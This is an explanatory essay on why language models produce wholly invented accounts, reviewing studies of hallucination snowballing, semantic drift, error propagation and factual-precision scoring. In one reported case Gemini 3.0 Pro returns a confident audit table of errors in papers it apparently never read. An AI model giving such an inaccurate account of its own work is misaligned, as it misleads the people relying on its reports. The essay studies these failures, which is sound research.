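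- Given these twelve flights, can you get from this city to that one? (You never could.)

A model that gives a wrong answer can often justify it only with another false claim. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it said he attended Bowdoin.

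ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. They therefore had to answer in one step questions that take many steps to work out, and their explanations then had to agree with the answer already in the text. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%, though these scores partly reflect which word each model tends to choose, since the right answer never changes within a set. When given their false supporting claims on their own, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

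Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the wrong answers, including all those about senators. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of the time it had made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. An error partway through the reasoning can also lead to more false claims. ChatGPT once counted three flights out of a city that had two, then listed a third flight that did not exist.

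This is good evidence that one error can cause another, because the model had the information to avoid the second. It is harder to apply to the Cummins text, because Zhang and colleagues count a false claim as snowballed only if the model can recognise it as false in isolation. A model with no information about a rugby player would probably fail that check for every club it named, so most of an invented career would fall outside the definition even if the first error had caused all the others. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that snowballing also happens in open-ended text.

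*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats a model's knowledge as associations between pieces of text and what tends to follow them, a mechanism that doesn't require the model to recognise anything. A false premise from the user, or a wrong answer already in the conversation, strengthens the association with further false output, just as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, the words "Super League" in the Cummins text would make Wigan and Warrington more likely, whether or not he ever played there.

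### True claims first, false ones later

In longer texts, the first thing to establish is where the false claims are. Spataru and colleagues measured semantic drift, the pattern in which a text states true claims first and mostly false ones after some point. Their score tries every place to split the text and keeps the best one:

$$SD(P)=\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}(1-s_i)\right]$$

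Here *N* is the number of atomic claims in the text *P*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if claim *i* is true and 0 if it is false. The first term in the brackets is the share of true claims before the split, and the second is the share of false claims after it. The best split, *k*, is the drift point. In one of the paper's examples, it comes after the eighth claim. 88% of the claims before it are true and 78% of those after it are false, so the score is 0.83.

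A text with one true claim followed by nine false ones, which is roughly the Cummins text, scores a perfect 1. A text whose claims are all false or all true scores 0.5. The score therefore measures the order of the claims, not how many are false. Researchers can require a minimum number of claims on each side of the split, so that one true opening claim is not enough for a high score. With a minimum of three, the Cummins text would drop to about 0.67.

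Across 500 biographies by LLaMa2-70B, the average score was 0.78. Excluding the 20 wholly false texts and the 21 wholly true ones raised it to 0.80. To test whether chance could explain the scores, Spataru and colleagues shuffled the true and false labels within the texts that drifted most clearly, about 40% of the total. On average, at most 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the real order.

The drift also starts early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point was within the first 10% of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten true claims before the first false one. Larger models did not drift less. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.76 for drift and GPT-4 scored 0.78, although GPT-4's factual precision was higher (53.5% against 34.8%).

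We would expect this pattern if the first false claim caused the later ones. We would equally expect it if the model ran out of things it knew, especially since biographies tend to open with a nationality and an occupation, which are easy to get right. The results for little-known people slightly favour the second explanation. Their scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. Spataru and colleagues think the low group may be people the model has only murky information about, so that it mixes true and false claims throughout. If one error were enough to make everything after it false, we would expect few such texts.

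In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately made models run out of facts by giving them prompts such as the start of a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. As a list went on, the models moved from correct items to invented ones and then to repetition. The text about Queen Suthida also ended in repetition.

They also put invented names into real list questions, such as a request for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, who is not a known manga artist. The Pythia models, a family of open models in eight sizes, never abstained. Those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers. The larger ones invented over 30%.

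The model had no true facts about Tanemura to run out of, and it didn't have to make a mistake first to produce false ones. But the prompt contained a false central claim, that Tanemura drew manga, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ignorance from the effect of a false claim in the text. The instruction to list 25 items also gave the model little room to stop, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use.

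### Three explanations tested on GPT-4o

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate the explanations directly. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for biographies of 183 people at five different lengths, and checked the claims against Wikipedia and then Google. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They considered three reasons for this:

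- Error propagation: early errors lead to later ones.
- Long context: a longer preceding text makes it harder for the model to stay accurate.
- Facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to include details it is less sure of.

Long context was the easiest explanation to rule out. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and only the career section was scored. That section's precision stayed at about 92.5% when the early-life section grew from 100 to 400 words.

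To test for facts exhaustion, where a model runs short of facts on a topic, they compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two. If facts were running short, precision should rise with the split, and it did. Precision for early life and career together rose from 86.0% to 88.3%, and the other pairs of topics improved by similar amounts.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own examples fits this explanation less well. The 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, wrongly lists him as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. They present this as the kind of shaky detail that a model adds when it needs more words. But the 100-word version gives the correct start date, February 2010, so the model was able to produce it.

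They tested error propagation in two ways. First, they coded each claim in a biography as 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true, and calculated how strongly each claim's value correlates with that of the claim *k* places later:

$$r_k=\frac{d_1d_{1+k}+d_2d_{2+k}+\dots+d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_N^2},\qquad d_t=x_t-\bar x$$

Here, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the value for claim *t*, and *x̄* is the average for the whole biography. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims (*k* = 1) and close to zero at greater distances. The results for GPT-3.5 were similar, and Llama 3.1 8B had a neighbour correlation of 0.18. False claims therefore cluster a little, but a false claim doesn't noticeably raise the chance that the claim five places later is also false.

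The second test is more direct because it introduces an error on purpose. The researchers took the first sentence of each biography, had a model falsify something in it, and let GPT-4o continue from each version. For example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changed from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The precision of the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but that of the second sentence barely changed (92.0% against 91.5%). Everything after the first sentence was 90.79% precise with the original opening and 91.17% with the falsified one.

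So the damage did not spread, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decline happens mainly because reliable facts run out. This is convincing for invented details. But the instructions for falsifying the sentence forbade any change to its main point and suggested changing places, dates and minor career details. The altered sentence about Harrison Ford, for example, still correctly identified him as an American actor.

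In their example of the radio host Mike Trivisonno, the falsified opening moved him from Cleveland to Cincinnati. In the next sentence, GPT-4o gave him a talk show on a Cleveland station, and it ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. It had enough correct information about him to contradict the false city. A model writing about Cummins would have had little information to contradict a false club. Nobody in this experiment tried changing who the person was.

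### Bias, risk and the next false claim

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026), a single-author preprint, seems to find instead that false claims lead to more false claims, and more so in larger models. The main evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Claude, with web search, labelled each claim as supported or not, and no human checked a sample of the labels.

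He compares the model at each token with a larger one, which he calls the oracle. For any candidate token *x*, their disagreement is

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x)$$

where *p<sub>M</sub>* is the model's probability for the token and *p<sub>O</sub>* is the oracle's. Averaged over the tokens that the model might pick, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{risk}}$$

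Bias is the average disagreement (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). Risk is the variance of the disagreement across candidates. Suppose a model naming a player's birthplace gives two towns a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreement is then −0.59 for the first town and 1.61 for the second. Its average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. Most of the error is risk. The model is as likely to pick the town with the low oracle probability as the other one, and whichever it picks becomes part of the text.

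The model's own uncertainty can't substitute for the risk, which can't be calculated without the oracle's probabilities. Both jump at the start of the first false claim, but the uncertainty falls halfway back to normal within one token, while the risk takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. Chakrabarti concludes that the model quickly becomes confident again while continuing from a bad premise, which may be one reason some detectors miss later false claims. Four or five tokens is only a few words, so an effect that lasts this long might connect one claim to the next, but hardly to the end of a biography.

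To see whether false claims do follow one another, he counted pairs of consecutive claims. He restricted the main count to "mixed" responses, which contain at least one true and one false claim, so that subjects the model knows nothing about would not distort the result:

| Model | Chance of a false claim after a true one | Chance after a false one | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
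| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

The relative risk is the chance of a false claim after a false one divided by the chance after a true one. Chakrabarti bases his conclusion about larger models on its rise from 1.08 to 1.71. The last column subtracts one chance from the other, which he doesn't do. It shows that a false claim adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of another at every model size from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones, though they also make fewer after false ones.

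His abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable", a claim that has the same problem. On open-domain questions, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims are false at the start of a response, and the rate rises by about 153% to roughly 28% by the end. Qwen3-0.6B starts at 63%. The larger model's rate rises more steeply relative to its starting point, but it ends far below the smaller model's starting rate.

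### Reducing the risk during writing

Chakrabarti also ran an intervention, which could be better evidence of cause than counting pairs. The oracle runs alongside the model and flags each point where the model assigns an unusually low probability to the oracle's preferred token. At or just after that point, a program changes the model's probabilities for a couple of tokens so that the model's disagreement with the oracle varies less between candidates but keeps the same average. The model then continues, and Claude checks the claims.

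This removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the response for six models from three families. For example, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 60.6% to 39.4% for OLMo-3-7B. Increasing the variation instead did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from disturbing the text.

These are best-case figures, as Chakrabarti says. The method needs a stronger model at every step, and he chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 responses per model. The program also made corrections throughout each response, at 16 to 48 of about 255 tokens, so the test can't isolate how the first false claim affected later ones. Some of the improvement may come from information the oracle adds, because the program uses the oracle's probabilities to decide which words to make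 less likely.

A second version of the intervention, which is closer to the question, changed only the words between one false claim and the next claim, and prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. This evidence is weak because Chakrabarti picked pairs in which the second claim had been false, so almost any change that made the model choose different words would produce some true ones. In his own count of pairs from Qwen3-8B, half the claims that follow a false one are true, and the intervention prevented 33–39% of the second false claims for that model. He did not compare this with having the model sample the words again without the intervention.

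### How far the two studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues call error propagation weak, and Chakrabarti calls it dominant, but their measurements are close. The correlation between neighbouring claims is roughly the chance that a claim is false after a false one, minus the chance that it is false after a true one. In Chakrabarti's mixed responses this is 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues found 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size.

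The correlation for GPT-4o was lower, at about 0.1, but so was its error rate, and when errors are rare, a weak correlation can correspond to a high relative risk. If about 9% of its claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means the chance of a false claim is about 8% after a true one and 18% after a false one. That is a relative risk of about 2.2, higher than any in Chakrabarti's mixed responses. The conversion is rough because the two papers average over responses differently, but the result is compatible with his finding that the relative risk is higher in stronger models.

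Zhao and colleagues disagree with Chakrabarti about why claims get worse over the course of a text. Zhao and colleagues think the model runs out of reliable facts. Chakrabarti thinks it often has the right candidate available but selects the wrong one, as GPT-4o may have done with Kakru's appointment. Neither paper settles this. Chakrabarti's intervention supports the idea that better choices were available, but it relied on a stronger model. Neighbouring claims also tend to be about the same thing, which is a problem for the counts of neighbouring pairs even when they are restricted to mixed responses. If a model has reliable information about an actor's films but not his schooling, it may get his school and graduation year wrong in succession without one error causing the other.

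Falsifying the first sentence avoids this problem because the researchers chose the error themselves. The result is therefore the best available evidence on whether a false detail damages the rest of a text. For GPT-4o, it doesn't, at least when the model has plenty of correct information about the person.

### How long a run of false claims can get

None of this yet explains a text that is false from beginning to end. Chakrabarti's figures can be used to work out how often neighbouring claims alone would produce one, although he doesn't do this calculation. Suppose that the chance of a false claim depends only on whether the previous claim was false. With a chance of 0.29 after a true claim and a relative risk of 1.71, the chance after a false claim is 0.29 × 1.71, or about 0.50. If *q* is that chance and *L* is the length of a run of false claims, then

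$$P(L\ge n)=q^{\,n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[L]=\frac{1}{1-q}$$

When *q* is 0.50, the average run is two claims long, and the chance that a run reaches 20 claims is 0.5<sup>19</sup>, or about two in a million.

Both figures come from the same sample, 5,361 pairs of claims from Qwen3-8B. But this is the sample of mixed responses, which leaves out wholly false texts by definition, so it could make long runs look rarer than they are. Chakrabarti also gives figures for all responses, and the table compares the two:

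| Qwen3-8B sample | False after true | False after false | Average run | Runs reaching 9 claims | Runs reaching 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed responses | 0.29 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1 in 256 | 2 in a million |
| All responses | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.9 | 1 in 31 | 280 in a million |

This kind of chain could therefore occasionally produce a short text like the one on Cummins, with about nine false claims in a row, but practically never a wholly false full biography. Yet 20 of LLaMa2-70B's 500 biographies, which averaged more than 40 claims, were wholly false. LLaMa2-70B is a different model with a higher error rate, so the numbers don't transfer exactly. But for the same kind of chain to make 4% of its texts wholly false at that length, the chance that a false claim is followed by another would have to be about 0.94.

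The results for Chakrabarti's smallest model support the same conclusion. Of its 8,064 pairs, 5,648 (about 70%) come from responses that were not mixed. Almost all of those responses must have been wholly false, because leaving out wholly true ones would have raised the chance of a false claim after a true one, and that chance is 0.74 with or without the unmixed responses. Leaving them out lowers the chance of a false claim after a false one from 0.95 to 0.80. Most of the apparent snowballing in this model is therefore a difference between whole responses, some of which are false throughout. Errors may really have propagated from start to finish in some of the excluded responses, so 0.80 is probably a little too low.

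The chain assumes that a claim's chance of being false depends only on the previous claim, and that these chances are the same for every subject and every point in a text. Either assumption could be wrong. Wholly false biographies are evidence that at least one of them is, and that something affects all the claims in a text together. The correlations in Zhao and colleagues' study can't show what it is, because their formula subtracts each biography's own average, which removes anything that affects all of its claims equally. For a wholly false biography, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

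One possible shared cause is ignorance of the subject. Chakrabarti tested his models on names from real conversations with chatbots. Half the names had no Wikipedia page. Claims got worse towards the end of a text for both groups of names, and he concludes that the amount of available information mainly affects how many claims are false at the start. A model with no information about a subject would have a high chance of error at every claim, so the chain's figure of 0.50, an average over many subjects, would be far too low for it.

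The other possible cause is a false central claim, which stays in the text and can directly affect every later claim, not just the next one. If a text has already described Cummins as a Great Britain international, a model can write a tenth sentence consistent with that claim without using the ninth. Zhao and colleagues could test this by giving GPT-4o an opening that changes a person's identity instead of a birth date. If that person were Trivisonno, GPT-4o might well return to Cleveland radio despite the false opening.

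The two causes probably work together in an invented account. Because the model doesn't know the facts, its first claim is likely to be false, and nothing it knows will contradict that claim later. The first claim then affects which falsehoods come next. Ignorance alone would explain why the clubs listed for Cummins are wrong, but not why they all fit a single career.

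## Where the invented details come from and why they fit together

The clubs in the Cummins text fit a single career because a model picks each detail to suit both the kind of thing it is describing and the details already in the text. Let *s* be the subject's name, *k* the kind of thing it is, and *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on the details in order. For a familiar subject, the next detail depends heavily on *s*, which is how GPT-4o returned Mike Trivisonno to Cleveland after a false opening had moved him to Cincinnati. For an unfamiliar subject, the name adds almost nothing, and

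$$P(d_i\mid s,k,d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})\;\approx\;P(d_i\mid k,d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

For Cummins, the right-hand side is the probability of a detail for any rugby player with the career described so far.

The details agree because each one depends on those before it. For example, all four of Cummins's clubs play rugby league. Suppose half the clubs in a model's training text play league and half play rugby union. If the model drew four clubs independently, all four would play the same code only one time in eight. But most players stay in one code, so once the text contains "Wigan", another league club is far more likely than a union club, and the four will usually match. The model can therefore produce a consistent career without a plan or any information about Cummins.

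This explanation is an inference. It fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the attention heads that fetch facts attend less to unknown names, but nobody seems to have tested it on whole invented accounts. If it is right, invented details should be ones that are common among real things of the same kind, and other models trained on similar text should also assign them high probability. The wording of the request and the rest of the context should also affect what the model invents.

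### Technical details that match real documentation

Technical documentation follows fixed patterns, so it is a good place to look for typical details. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of which nobody could fulfil as worded. Some were mathematically impossible, and others named a software package, compiler flag or algorithm that does not exist. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining responses were acceptable, such as those that corrected a misspelled name.

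One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package for loading a program's settings from a file. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options, a TypeScript version and a warning not to put the settings files under version control. Its response passes all three tests for an invented account.

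A real package called dotenv does the same job as the invented one, and its options include `path`, `encoding` and `debug`. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the invented package the same three options. The warning about version control is good advice for any package of this kind.

Other invented specifications follow real patterns just as closely. When asked about a nonexistent flag for the Rust compiler, `-Zsecure-runtime`, gpt-oss 120B wrote that the flag was unstable and needed a "nightly" test version of the compiler. Both are true of real flags that start with `-Z`. The model then added install commands and a table of symptoms and fixes. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an invented Rust package the version number 0.1.0, which Rust's tools assign to new packages by default.

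Models often take details from the invented name too. `regex_jit`, the package with the version number, sounds like a tool that compiles regular expressions just in time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 described it as one. A name with no obvious flaw is therefore enough for a model to start inventing details. The models hallucinated on 94% of requests for invented packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript, but on only 14% of requests with a misspelled real name.

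Sometimes a model makes an account consistent by changing what the request means. Dasu and colleagues asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", an invented method that supposedly indexed a string using a constant amount of memory. Gpt-oss 120B wrote a description in the style of a research paper, credited the method to a mix of real and invented authors, and redefined "constant" to exclude the memory used for the stored data. Every model in the test hallucinated on this request.

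Dasu and colleagues classify 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications, which are complete answers with no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These shares are rough because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels, and it agreed with human labels of this kind on only 67% of a sample of 42 hallucinations. The models were all open-weight, so the rates may not apply to closed ones.

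About 21% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications in which the code could run and only the comments or explanation were false. For example, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual guaranteeing that a certain kind of memory write could not be interrupted halfway, then built a data structure that relied on this guarantee. In other cases, a model wrote ordinary code with real packages and attached the fictional name to it. These cases are less clearly invented accounts, because the code would still work for some other purpose if the false description were removed.

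### Details that other models would also pick

If models trained on similar text find the same details typical, one model should be able to guess what another has invented. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, all now old. One model made up a concept in a subject such as physics or law, wrote a four-choice question about it and marked one answer as correct. Another model then answered the question in a new session. Since the concept does not exist, the answering model has no fact to recall, and random guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time.

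The answering models matched the marked answer 54% of the time. In a second version, the first model wrote a paragraph explaining the concept before it wrote the question. The answering models received only the question, but they matched the marked answer 86% of the time. Both figures exclude refusals, which were much more common in the first version for some models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered 44% of the questions written without a paragraph and 87% of those written with one.

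Superficial clues explain part of this. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked answer was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. Zhou and colleagues also tried picking the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. This matched the marked answer about a third of the time without a paragraph and about half the time with one, well below 54% and 86%. Three researchers who answered 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

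Two further results may help explain why the details in long accounts fit together. When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were easier for other models to answer. Long questions were also easier than short ones. Both results are consistent with each detail narrowing the choice of the next. But a longer question may simply contain more clues, and Zhou and colleagues note that the relationship with length is only a correlation.

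The results were weaker for stories. One question was about the message hidden in an antique locket that a character found in a basement. The marked answer was "a secret code", and the other options were map coordinates, an old photograph and an apology. Models chose the marked answer for 54% of such questions, and for only 58% when the first model had written the story beforehand. An invented life is more like a story than like a concept in physics, because most events in a life leave many possibilities for what happens next. The 86% therefore probably overstates how well one model could predict another's invented biography.

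The similarity seems to come from the first stage of training, on raw text. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well before chat training as after it. Older models with up to 20 billion parameters scored at or just above chance, but such models were also poor at multiple-choice questions about real facts, so their scores are weak evidence about which answers they treat as typical.

In all of these tests, the researchers asked the models to make something up, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucination. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but two studies compare what different models invent when they are supposed to be accurate, and their results differ. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55% of invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items in the code. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*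 (2026) found that models rarely invent the same reference. When at least three models gave the same reference, it matched a real publication 95.6% of the time.

These findings are compatible if models assign similar probabilities to the typical options but sample among them at random. If two models each spread their probability evenly over the same 1,000 believable titles, they will pick the same title only once in 1,000 tries on average. The titles that chatbots invented for Kalai's dissertation fit this pattern. Two models are more likely to produce the same package name, because package names are short and built from a small set of common parts.

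### Details that fit the request

The request also tells a model what a good answer would look like, and the model can produce something of that form without the facts to fill it. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine. One was a misspelling, one reversed a claim (replacing "robust" with "fragile", for instance), and one was an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers, giving it links to the documents instead of the text:

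| Test | Documents | Documents per batch | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single document | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batch | 10 | 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batch | 48 | 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model reported no difficulty and returned a table in the requested format. The table listed errors that appear in none of the documents, including "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "disco-dancing warehouse", with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons for each. The inventions have the same absurd style as the planted phrases, and the warehouse also suits a paper on supply chains.

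Each row on its own is an invented detail about a real paper. The table also implies that the model had read the documents, and if it had not, the whole table is an invented account of an audit.

The model had quite possibly not read the documents. Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the batches, but concede that the model may have failed to open the links. Failure to open the links seems more likely. The model found 71% of the errors in the batch of seven documents, and one more document per batch should not have reduced this to 2.8% unless text from earlier batches had built up in the same conversation. They do not report whether it had. By the published counts, "dolphin choir" must have appeared in 29 of the 48 documents, so a model that had read even a few would probably have seen it.

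This was a single run of one model, which is too little to estimate how often audits go wrong in this way. It is still a clear example of a model giving the expected kind of answer with almost none of the right content. The model presumably got the idea that there were absurd phrases to find from the request, or from the few passages it did read.

The tone of a request may matter too. Dasu and colleagues worded their programming tasks in ten different ways. Requests for an example to put in internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 44% for a "quick question" and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. This may be because people who write internal documentation rarely mention that a package does not exist, whereas people who answer beginners' questions often correct them. The size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval 8 to 34 percentage points).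 Each task also had only one wording, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

### Stray text that becomes part of the story

Models can also build a narrative from text that nobody meant them to treat as content. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner in messaging apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that the automatic checks had missed and classified four as fabrications.

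In the clearest case, a malformed character in text scraped from the web broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. Because of a logging mistake, the system saved the error messages where summaries of the owner's notes belonged. A model assigned to find signals across these summaries then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

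Wu argues that the model wrote about trouble on a platform because that is the most probable story to contain the vocabulary of error codes. This fits the account of coherence given above. The model was supposed to write about industry news, its context was full of errors, and a platform crisis is a typical piece of industry news that involves errors. Wu believes that redirecting the log messages fixed the problem, but Wu made several repairs together, so it is unclear which were necessary.

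In the second case, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as one of the assistant's own messages. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a task to follow up on the alert. It then told the owner to change the disk permissions of a system program. In the third case, a model writing a digest received a list of relevant research papers without a note on why they were there. It concluded that the owner's project must have been released, and announced the release under an internal version number.

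In the fourth case, a call to the model failed, and a backup script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it, so no model invented anything. The invented release started from true but unlabeled information. A model therefore turned error messages or old alerts into a story in only two cases, the platform crisis and the reply about the alert.

These examples come from one system and don't show how common such failures are elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, also classified the incidents and wrote the paper, and no independent annotator checked the classification. But the platform crisis shows that a model can invent an account even when the subject isn't obscure and the user hasn't made a false assumption, since Hugging Face is a well-known company and the request was reasonable.

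### Whether imaginative models hallucinate more

If fiction and invented accounts both consist of typical details that fit together, models that are good at fiction might also hallucinate more. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 79 models with a benchmark called Whiteboard. All the models answered the same 80 prompts, and a scoring program with fixed rules rated each response for imagination, meaning new content that the prompt permits, and hallucination, meaning content that the prompt does not support.

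Two of the prompts ask for a story that keeps to a short list of facts. In one, the facts are that a character called Priya remembers left and right by touch and that a marble floor has raised cracks. A model had her feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. That detail is new but relies only on the listed facts. In the other, Otto can identify coins by weight and has to return a lost pouch. A model wrote that the weight of the coins led him to Sima's spice stall, where Sima recognised the pouch as belonging to a regular customer who always bought cumin. Nothing on the list supports either claim, although a customer who buys cumin is a typical detail for a spice stall.

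Tang and colleagues calculated 189 correlations between seven types of imagination and nine types of hallucination, using three scoring methods. Of these, 23 remained significant after corrections for the number of tests and the models' general ability, and 22 of the 23 were negative. For instance, models that wrote better stories within the given facts added fewer unsupported details (a correlation of −0.66 with one scoring method). The correlation was also negative within each of the 55 prompts whose scores varied enough to calculate it.

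The overall relationship is much less certain. The correlation between total imagination and total hallucination was −0.41, but it shrank to −0.09 after controlling for general ability. That control may overcorrect, because the measure of ability is partly based on imagination scores. Ratings by human annotators, who did not use the program's rules, gave a correlation of only −0.14.

The definitions also partly predict a negative relationship, because a response needs the prompt's support to score well on imagination. Tang and colleagues describe each of their strongest pairs as one operation seen from two sides. For example, a model that keeps to a list of facts will tend to score well for grounded storytelling and add few unsupported details. They conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, but their results better support the narrower claim that models which invent well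 within stated limits also tend to stay within those limits.

Permitted and unsupported details could still have a common source. Every model could produce both by picking what is typical, with the better models keeping more often to what the prompt permits. Comparing models with one another cannot detect a process that they all share. Whiteboard also does not compare the coherence of false and true passages, so it does not settle an earlier claim, which Tang and colleagues attribute to Sui and colleagues (2024), that confabulated text is more story-like and coherent than truthful text. Its story prompts state their limits in full, whereas a request for a biography of Steve Cummins gives the model no list of facts to keep to.

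## Why counting false claims misses the difference

Researchers score the biography of Steve Cummins by counting its false claims, just as they do for the biography of a real person with a few wrong dates. The count measures how much of a text is false, but not whether the false claims are scattered mistakes or parts of one invented account.

### How a long text gets its score

Calculating factual precision takes three steps. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, a program looks for evidence on each one, and a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. FActScore, SAFE and BAFE all work this way and differ mainly in the evidence they use.

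In the automatic version of FActScore (2023), Min and colleagues check each claim in a biography by retrieving five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and asking a model whether the claim is true or false. Paying people to check the claims instead cost about $4 per biography.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims using Google Search. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, describes it as running on GPT-3.5. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for instance replacing "the film" with a title. It then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, runs five searches by default for each remaining claim, and judges the claim from the results.

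Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (2025), the method behind their study of response length, as a cheaper combination of the two. It checks every claim against a Wikipedia page. Only the claims that fail go on to a rewrite and a single Google search. To compare the methods, three annotators checked 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict served as the truth:

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
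|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google Search | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore because the annotators could use the whole internet, whereas Min and colleagues only meant to measure support in Wikipedia. For example, one biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore counts it as unsupported because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

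Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2% for FActScore. This is compatible with 30% disagreement because their figure compares average scores for a whole model, so wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, one version of the method came within 0.4 points of the human average and another missed it by 6.8 points, but the second version was better at identifying individual unsupported claims (an F1 score of 80.2 against 70.5, where 100 is perfect). A method can therefore be good at estimating how many claims are false but less good at finding them.

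Searching more widely also confirms true claims that are not evidence about the text's subject. Hackford directed the film whether or not Flaherty was in it, so confirming that he directed it reveals nothing about Flaherty. Suppose the Cummins text, with one true claim in about ten, also contained three true claims about the history of the Super League. A method that searches the web would find support for all three, and precision would rise from 10% to about 31%, although the career would be just as invented. SAFE's relevance check might remove such claims, but BAFE has no such check, partly because earlier research found that it also removes relevant claims.

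### Three biographies with twenty claims each

Suppose three biographies each contain 20 atomic claims. Biography A has 12 true claims and 8 false ones, in the repeating order true, true, false, true, false. Biography B has 12 true claims followed by 8 false ones. Every claim in biography C is false. A and B both correctly identify their subject.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 60% | 60% | 0% |
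| Drift score | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Longest run of false claims | 1 | 8 | 20 |
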